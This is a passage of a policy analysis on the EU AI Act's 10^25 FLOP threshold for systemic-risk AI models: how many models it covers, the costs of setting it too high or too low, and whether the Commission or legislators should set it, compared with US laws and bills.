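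Epoch AI compiled its mid-2025 list of 33 models from leading developers' recent releases, top-ranked models on benchmarks and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It found no biology, audio or game-playing models of this size, but included three video generators. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and nine other developers made the rest.

Most of the compute estimates behind the list are uncertain. Epoch AI labels nine of its compute figures as high-precision and 14 as low-precision, and treats the other ten models as speculative. Inferring compute from benchmark scores can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. In a check on models with known compute, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, nearly twice the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24.

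It also includes models whether or not they are available in the Union, and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. It is therefore not a list of the models that the AI Act covers. But Epoch AI warns that it often adds models to its database some time after their training and leaves out unannounced ones.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 by the end of the year, but it is also a forecast, so it does not confirm theirs. The AI Office should know the true number from providers' notifications, so the Commission could largely end the public uncertainty by publishing its list of systemic-risk models.

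### The cost of covering too many models

Epoch AI's list supports the complaint that 10^25 had become too low. Of the 25 models with a compute estimate, 11 were trained with no more compute than GPT-4, released in March 2023. They include GPT-4 itself, both Inflection models and Mistral Large. By mid-2025, most of the 11 would have been hard to describe as matching the most advanced models.

France had a stake in the threshold because the only European models on the list are Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, with estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Mistral alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that the coming rules would affect. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have freed both Mistral models from the presumption but kept it for GPT-4o, Claude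 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Germany had no model on the list, so any benefit to German developers would have been for models they had yet to build.

The cost of the extra duties to these companies is harder to estimate. There seems to be no reliable public figure per model, and the governments' complaints don't measure it. But some of the work, such as setting up an incident-reporting system or securing the weights, probably costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. Grok 4 took about 45 times as much compute to train as Mistral Large, so an equal cost would be about 45 times higher per training operation for Mistral.

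Delay makes compliance more expensive relative to training even if the duties stay the same, because training at a given scale gets cheaper. Suppose a 10^25 FLOP run cost €30 million in late 2023 and the fixed part of compliance costs €1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. Compliance then adds about 3% to the cost of training. If the same run costs 30% as much three years later, as Epoch AI's trend in chip prices implies, training costs €9 million and compliance adds about 11%. The companies that newly cross the threshold also tend to be smaller and further behind the frontier.

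The AI Office would also have to spread its staff over more models. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, or one for every two of the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026. With a threshold of 10^26 and 24 models, there would be one and a half people per model. These ratios are crude because the unit is only part of the AI Office and a single team can assess several models from the same company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and its resources.

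The AI Office has so far not divided its attention evenly among companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the first safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and firms from China. A separate set of questions, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies according to Virkkunen and more than 30 according to Mondaq.

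Such informal selection saves the AI Office time, but only while the office is sending questions. It does little for a small company above the threshold. The company must still meet every obligation, and the Commission can still fine it. Virkkunen told TVN24 that assessing models was becoming harder and required a great deal of expertise and enough time. In November the AI Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask outside experts for input on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. If such evaluations become routine, the number of models will matter more.

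### The cost of covering too few

The same list shows the opposite error. Epoch AI thinks training o3-mini, like o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, yet o3-mini beat both reference models on Hobbhahn and colleagues' composite test. If Epoch AI is right, Mistral Large exceeded the threshold by a tenth and Inflection-2.5 exceeded it narrowly, if at all, but the presumption missed o3-mini, which was much closer to the frontier than either.

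Qwen2.5-72B, which fell about a fifth short of the threshold, is a milder case. The Act's extra duties exist partly to find out whether a capable model is dangerous, which a high score on that test does not show for either model. If the provider of a model below the threshold does not examine it for systemic risks, the model may be released without anyone having done so.

A higher compute threshold would add to this error. At 10^26 FLOP, only two of the 25 models with a compute estimate, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, would still have been covered by the presumption in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4, with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen outside it, even though Hobbhahn and colleagues considered it a realistic reference model for July 2025. The Commission would have had trouble explaining why the presumption no longer covered a model good enough to serve as a reference for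 the frontier.

This weakens the case for the change that Erben and colleagues recommended, at least for that date. A smaller increase, to 3 × 10^25, would have been easier to defend. The presumption would no longer have covered 14 of the 25 models, including every model trained with no more compute than GPT-4, but it would still have covered Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the compute estimates are rough, so the result for any one model is uncertain, but the AI Office could have repeated the exercise with providers' own figures. The threshold would have needed revising again sooner than after a tenfold increase, which may be why the debate centred on a factor of ten.

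The Commission has not adopted any benchmarks, which would have been the natural remedy for efficient models such as o3-mini. The governments that wanted a higher compute threshold were asking it to correct only one of the two errors. Correcting both requires a higher threshold and a capability test that catches strong models below it. Delay in raising the threshold hurts smaller developers, while delay in adopting a test leaves strong models unexamined that might harm people.

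So far there is little sign that this second kind of harm has occurred. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had models above the current threshold. Uuk relays a report that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the Union was affected and what they had changed in response. A different compute threshold would not have let the Commission ask sooner.

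A more important gap in those cases may be the stage at which the Act applies. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act's scope, so an incident in a developer's own test environment may not be covered. This may be slightly overstated, because the duties to assess risk also cover a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market. But changing the threshold would not settle whether the Act covers such incidents.

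### Whether designation, rebuttal and alerts make up for an old number

In theory, the Commission can designate efficient models below the threshold, with or without a qualified alert, and providers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk for weak models above it. There is little evidence that either has happened. A claim is circulating that the Commission designated three models in May 2026, but none of the Commission's publications seems to confirm it. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. News reports can add to this confusion. For example, Reuters described the July 2025 guidelines as help for models that the Commission "has determined" have systemic risks, although models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to have them without any such decision.

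Designation suits a small number of exceptional models, because the Commission has to make the case for designating each one. In February, the Commission put off the criteria for designation. It can still use the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but the delay suggests that designation was not its main answer to an outdated threshold.

The qualified alert could not be used until the Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. The panel had held its first meeting by 31 July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. No alert seems to have become public since, which is not surprising after a few months. An alert might also remain confidential while the Commission considers it.

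Rebuttal could relieve smaller companies of the extra duties, but only if they know what the Commission accepts. The Commission does not seem to have published any decision on a rebuttal, so a company with a model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has no precedent to rely on. It has to pay for the evidence, wait for an answer that has no deadline and prepare for the duties in case the rebuttal fails. A published decision on one model from the GPT-4 generation would help many providers, even with confidential details removed.

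All three routes also depend on the AI Office knowing which models exist and how their developers trained them. One objection in the open letter of November 2026 is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A company that under-reports its compute can avoid the presumption, and the Commission is unlikely to designate a model that it has no reason to examine. The information requests help only partly, because the AI Office has to know which companies to ask. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq.

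These tools can therefore soften individual mistakes for a while. They work less well when the threshold is wrong for a whole group of models, because a small staff must then decide on each model separately. On the mid-2025 list, 11 models were at or below GPT-4's compute, too many to treat as exceptions.

### The next date that matters

Delay has probably done only modest harm so far. Enforcement began only a few months ago, the AI Office has concentrated on about ten companies, and the grace period for older models, which runs until 2 August 2027, covers nearly every model on Epoch AI's list that is on sale in the Union. The companies most affected are those with newer models of moderate size and those that cannot tell which rules will apply to their next model.

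From August 2027, providers that still offer GPT-4-era models above 10^25 FLOP will have to evaluate them, assess their risks and meet the Act's other systemic-risk duties, unless they withdraw the models or persuade the Commission that the models pose no systemic risk. Some companies may already have replaced these models, which would make the problem smaller. But it would still be odd to require new safety work on a model that was average two years earlier.

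The Commission can still prevent this. Without an extension of the scrutiny period, it would have to adopt a higher threshold by early April 2027 for it to enter into force by 2 August. If preparation takes three or four months, it would have to start in December 2026 or early January. To leave time for Parliament or the Council to extend the scrutiny period, the Commission would have to adopt the act before its Christmas pause on 22 December, which is no longer realistic without a draft. Uuk expects the next AI Board meeting in early March, about a month before the April deadline.

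## Should an executive body set the threshold?

The Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold since August 2024 and has not used it. Parliament and the Council also left the number unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026, so the Commission's inaction is a weak reason to return the decision to them. The case for delegation depends more on how political the choice of a number is and what checks apply to the Commission's power.

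Few people in the European debate seem to have directly addressed whether an executive body should set the threshold. France and Germany asked the Commission for a higher threshold, which suggests that they accepted its power to set one. The open letter of November 2026 apparently did not address the question. It is easier to study in the United States, where several laws and bills assign the same decision to different bodies.

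### Speed, expertise and a clear number

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, agencies can write more detailed rules than a legislature, update them more easily and draw on more specialised knowledge. A statute takes far more time and political effort, but has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. The paper is about American law, but the same trade-off broadly applies in the EU, where the limits on delegated acts do not bind Parliament and the Council.

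A delegated act without an extension would be only about four months faster than the Digital Omnibus was. Its bigger advantage is that it deals with one subject. When the Commission proposes to amend the Act itself, governments and political groups can ask for unrelated changes in return for their votes, and companies cannot tell which of their duties will survive. The legislators could pass a one-article amendment if they agreed on the threshold, but a delegated act doesn't need them to vote in favour.

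The Commission is also better informed than Parliament, because providers have to tell the AI Office how much compute they used, and many keep that figure secret from everyone else. Parliament could ask the scientific panel for advice, but it could hardly debate confidential figures in public.

Expertise settles only part of the question, though. Suppose the panel found that 12 models matched the best in the field, including two below the threshold, and that 20 others above the threshold were a year behind. Whether it is worse to burden the 20 or to miss the two depends on how one weighs companies' interests against the public's, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority on that.

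A number that an agency updates is also clearer than a standard designed to update itself. California's legislators tried such a standard in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, a bill on AI safety. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models without anyone revising the law, but developers would have had to predict their models' performance to know whether the law applied. Legislators later dropped that test.

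*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, defends compute on similar grounds. It treats a compute threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and argues that the threshold needs an updating mechanism, partly because algorithms keep improving.

If the threshold only selects models for closer scrutiny, a mistake does less harm, so it matters less that unelected officials choose the number. But under the AI Act, the provider of a model that crosses the threshold must meet the full set of duties unless it successfully rebuts the classification. Some of those duties, such as evaluating the model, are a form of scrutiny, while securing the weights and reducing risks go further. This argument for letting officials set the threshold is therefore stronger for a low threshold that triggers only notification than for the one in Article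 51(2).

### Carey's objection to a movable rule

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, doubts that this kind of flexibility is an advantage. He argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty about AI a lasting part of the law. The legislators did not know which models would be dangerous, so they adopted a number based on past models and let the Commission revise it. He thinks this merely postpones the decision. Companies can't predict what the rule will become, even though they can predict the procedure for changing it. Any revision will also come late, because it will be based on models that already exist.

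He borrows the idea of an empty formula from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, meaning a rule that gives the impression of action but leaves the real decisions open. He considers the 10^25 FLOP threshold an empty formula because it does not identify any particular risk.

This criticism of the threshold is unfair, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. Carey also writes that the threshold rests on the false assumption that models below it cannot pose a systemic risk, but the Commission can designate such models. He expected the Commission to use delegated acts often, but so far it has not.

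One of his own examples supports letting the Commission revise the threshold. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the theory that fish stocks would recover if small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this, because removing the largest fish leaves behind a stock less likely to produce large fish. If only the legislature can change such a rule, the rule will reflect the old science until the legislature acts. A compute threshold can become outdated in the same way, and the science behind it changes much faster.

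Carey's point about predictability is stronger. A company can plan around a changing rule if it knows when the rule may change and for what reasons. Article 51(3) does not specify when the threshold will change or whether it will go up or down.

### A political choice with only a veto

A small change in the threshold can determine which companies bear the heavier duties. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption would cover one of the two Mistral models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and at 3 × 10^25 it would cover neither. The technical evidence is far too rough to show which figure better reflects the state of the art, so critics of delegation can fairly say that elected legislators should make the choice.

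The best reply is that legislators already made the main choice when they placed the extra duties on the most advanced models. This reply works for a large change that keeps pace with those models, such as a tenfold increase after several years of growth, but less well for a choice between two nearby numbers, where the definition gives little guidance and the effect on one company may matter most.

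Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's threshold but cannot amend it. In practice they have somewhat more influence, because they see drafts early and can threaten to object. That threat should work fairly well for a compute threshold, where the obvious compromise is a different number, but less well for benchmarks. An act on benchmarks would combine decisions about tasks, tools and the reference model, and Parliament could not reject one of them without rejecting the others.

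### The enforcer's interests and private lobbying

The Commission enforces the rules for systemic-risk models and also decides how many models they cover. It could lower the threshold to gain influence over more companies or raise it to reduce its workload. The temptation to raise it seems more realistic, because the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people. A staff shortage is not a lawful reason to raise the threshold, but estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so widely that the Commission could choose ones that support raising it.

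A separate body would have less of a conflict of interest than the Commission, but it would know less about which models the threshold wrongly covers and which it misses. The AI Office learns this from enforcement, and a body that never supervised a model would have to get it from the AI Office anyway. It seems better to let outsiders check the Commission's evidence than to move the decision to another body.

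Lobbying is harder to check because much of what the public knows about the Commission's plans for the threshold comes from journalists' reports of internal priorities or planned briefings. A large company with staff in Brussels can find out early what officials are considering, while a small developer may not hear of it until a draft appears.

However, the legislature was hardly more open when it set the original number. In 2023 the figure fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in nine days of closed negotiations, and it is still unclear why. By contrast, the public would normally have four weeks to comment on a delegated act. The Commission's earlier decision about whether to act at all is less visible, because it need not publish anything if it decides not to.

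### Investment plans and an unused power

Companies choose their computing budgets months before they start training, so a rule that changes often can upset their plans. This is mostly a problem when the threshold falls. If the Commission raised it, a company that had planned for the duties would have fewer to meet, although it might regret the money it had spent on compliance. A threshold that follows the largest training runs would normally only rise. Benchmarks are more disruptive, because each new reference model could change whether the duties apply to models that developers have already trained.

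The opposite complaint is that a power without a deadline may go unused, as this one has. Delegation can even make inaction easier, because the Commission can tell governments that it is considering the matter, and legislators can leave the number out of their negotiations because the Commission can change it. Something like this seems to have happened with the Omnibus, since the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider reform of digital rules. Without Article 51(3), France and Germany would have had a much stronger reason to raise the threshold in the Omnibus negotiations.

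A regular timetable would answer both complaints, though they sound contradictory. Companies would know when the threshold might change, and the Commission could not postpone its decision indefinitely without anyone noticing.

### How American laws and bills divide the decision

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave an agency the widest discretion. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes these figures as placeholders, because the order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The department could therefore have chosen a measure other than compute. But a president can withdraw an order as easily as issue one, and President Trump revoked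 this one when he took office in January 2025.

The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, gave an agency much less discretion. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. The legislature would have kept control over how small a developer the law could reach.

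California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and leaves any change to the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. This separates technical advice from political choice more cleanly than the AI Act does, but it would suit the EU less well, because Parliament and the Council took 250 days to pass even the unusually quick Omnibus. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets a figure of 10^26 in statute, but it is less clear whether the state's new oversight office could change that figure by rule.

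Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that under a 2025 US federal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10^26 figure, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a new threshold takes effect unless the legislators object.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules for updating the threshold of these measures. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending in committee in September. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10^26 figure by regulation, but not lower it. The Under Secretary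 would have to review the figure at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis. A new figure could take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication.

Several details of this scheme conflict. The official must choose the figure that best separates models presenting catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms allow smaller models to become dangerous, which is a reason to lower the figure, but the bill forbids lowering it. The official also could not reverse a mistaken increase. The 180 days' notice would mainly prolong duties for companies that the change would release from them, so a notice period makes more sense for a power to lower the threshold.

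The FRONTIER Act has a drafting error like the one in Article 51(3). Its clause on updates refers to subsections (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but that section numbers its definitions from 1 to 22. The intended reference is easy to guess, since l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is "frontier model".

| Measure | Figure | Who may change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force |
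| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Department of Commerce, which could also change the measure | Revoked in 2025 |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 and $100 million | State agency for compute, legislature for cost | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, after an agency's yearly recommendation | In force |
| 2025 federal bill | 10^26 | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress must approve | Not enacted |
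| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Commerce official, upwards only | Pending |

Under all of these measures, the old figure stays if nobody acts. SB 1047 expressly provided that 10^26 would remain in place after 2027 until the agency adopted a regulation.

American agencies also face two legal obstacles that the Commission does not. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that American courts recently stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They also now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. An express power to change a number, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, should largely avoid both obstacles.

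### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

In October 2026 a federal bill drafted by the AI developer Anthropic leaked to the press. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the company confirmed the proposal and its main aims, including independent evaluation of frontier models and a way for the government to block dangerous ones. The figure of 10^25 FLOP comes from David Sacks, a critic of the bill and former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

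Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that day calling for federal safety legislation (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that leading models used about 100 times as much compute as the proposed threshold and that large companies could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. His estimate of the compute gap was roughly right, since the largest training run known in July 2026 used about 50 times the proposed figure.

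Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley looks exaggerated for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and large developers will probably have trained many of them. Sacks has a point over a longer period, because training at a given scale keeps getting cheaper. But his objection is to a fixed threshold, and letting an agency raise the threshold as training runs grow would address most of it.

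Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the same draft for being too weak, partly because it would never let the Department of Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim considers this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance as fast as Anthropic does. He is writing about safety standards, but the same reasoning applies to a compute threshold.

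Anthropic may have had reasons to distrust executive discretion. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim thinks the draft reflects this treatment. An official who can change a threshold could do so to burden a company the government dislikes or spare one it favours. The Commission cannot name a company in a delegated act, but it could choose a number with one in mind. Parliament, the Council and the courts offer some protection against that, particularly if the Commission has to publish its evidence.

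American civil-society groups have been more concerned about companies writing their own rules. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to Senate leaders, asking Congress to empower the government to set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The letter supports delegation in general terms but does not discuss who should set a compute threshold. Carey has a similar concern about the AI Act, because developers help write the code of practice that determines how they meet their duties. The code does not cover updates to the threshold, so companies have less direct influence over the threshold than over the rules that follow from it.

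### Safeguards that could be added

The Commission could adopt some safeguards now, such as announcing a review date, asking the scientific panel for an opinion and explaining its decisions in public. These would bind it only if Parliament and the Council wrote them into the Act.

A fixed review date would do the most to prevent inaction. If the Act required a decision by 1 October each year, for example, a government or Parliament could sue once the Commission missed the date, as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals. The date would also help companies plan. The FRONTIER Act's two-year interval seems too long, because frontier training compute would grow 25-fold in that time at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year. Even if it grew only as fast as the record for the largest run did from 2023 to 2026, it would increase almost sixfold. A yearly review is about as frequent as the EU's procedure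 allows, and the Commission could often decide to leave the threshold unchanged.

The Commission should have to publish its reasons for keeping the threshold as well as for changing it. It should also publish the evidence it relied on, combining figures for individual models where they are confidential, and list its meetings on the subject. A company or government could then compare the stated reasons with the evidence. This would not prevent private lobbying, but it would make it harder for the Commission to adopt a lobbyist's number without a technical argument for it.

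Requiring an opinion from the scientific panel would make it harder for the Commission to set the threshold to suit its own workload. The panel could answer a narrow question, such as which models currently match the most advanced ones and how much compute they used. The Commission would still choose the number but would have to explain any departure from the panel's findings. The panel should not recommend a single figure as if the evidence dictated it, because the choice is partly political and the panel is even less accountable than the Commission. The panel would also need a deadline of perhaps two months and access to providers' figures that the AI Office could not block.

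Parliament and the Council could address the objection that the number is a political choice by setting a range. They might let the Commission choose any threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and reserve anything outside it for themselves. This would also rule out numbers so extreme that they amount to abolishing the presumption. But the range would eventually become outdated too. A threshold that started at the bottom would reach the top in just under three years if it grew fivefold a year, or in more than five years at the slower pace. The legislators would have to revisit the range about once in each five-year parliamentary term, which seems reasonable for a political decision.

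Requiring an active vote, as the 2025 federal bill does, would answer the same objection more completely. But it would also remove most of the advantages of delegation, and it is doubtful whether EU law allows it, because Article 290 mentions only objection and revocation as conditions that legislators may attach to delegated acts. A range gives legislators much of the same control in advance.

An expiry clause could force a decision, but its effect depends on what happens when the threshold expires. The existing five-year limit on the Commission's power puts little pressure on the Commission, because the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If each new threshold expired after two years with nothing to replace it, the presumption would disappear, and companies that wanted fewer duties would benefit from delay. Those companies would instead have a reason to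 press for a timely review if the threshold reverted to 10^25.

That second version would still create a risk for developers. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP while the threshold stood at 10^26 could become subject to the full duties because the Commission had missed a deadline. The Act could prevent this by applying the threshold in force when training began. This would also protect companies from ordinary reductions in the threshold, but the Commission would need to designate an older model individually if new evidence showed that it was dangerous.
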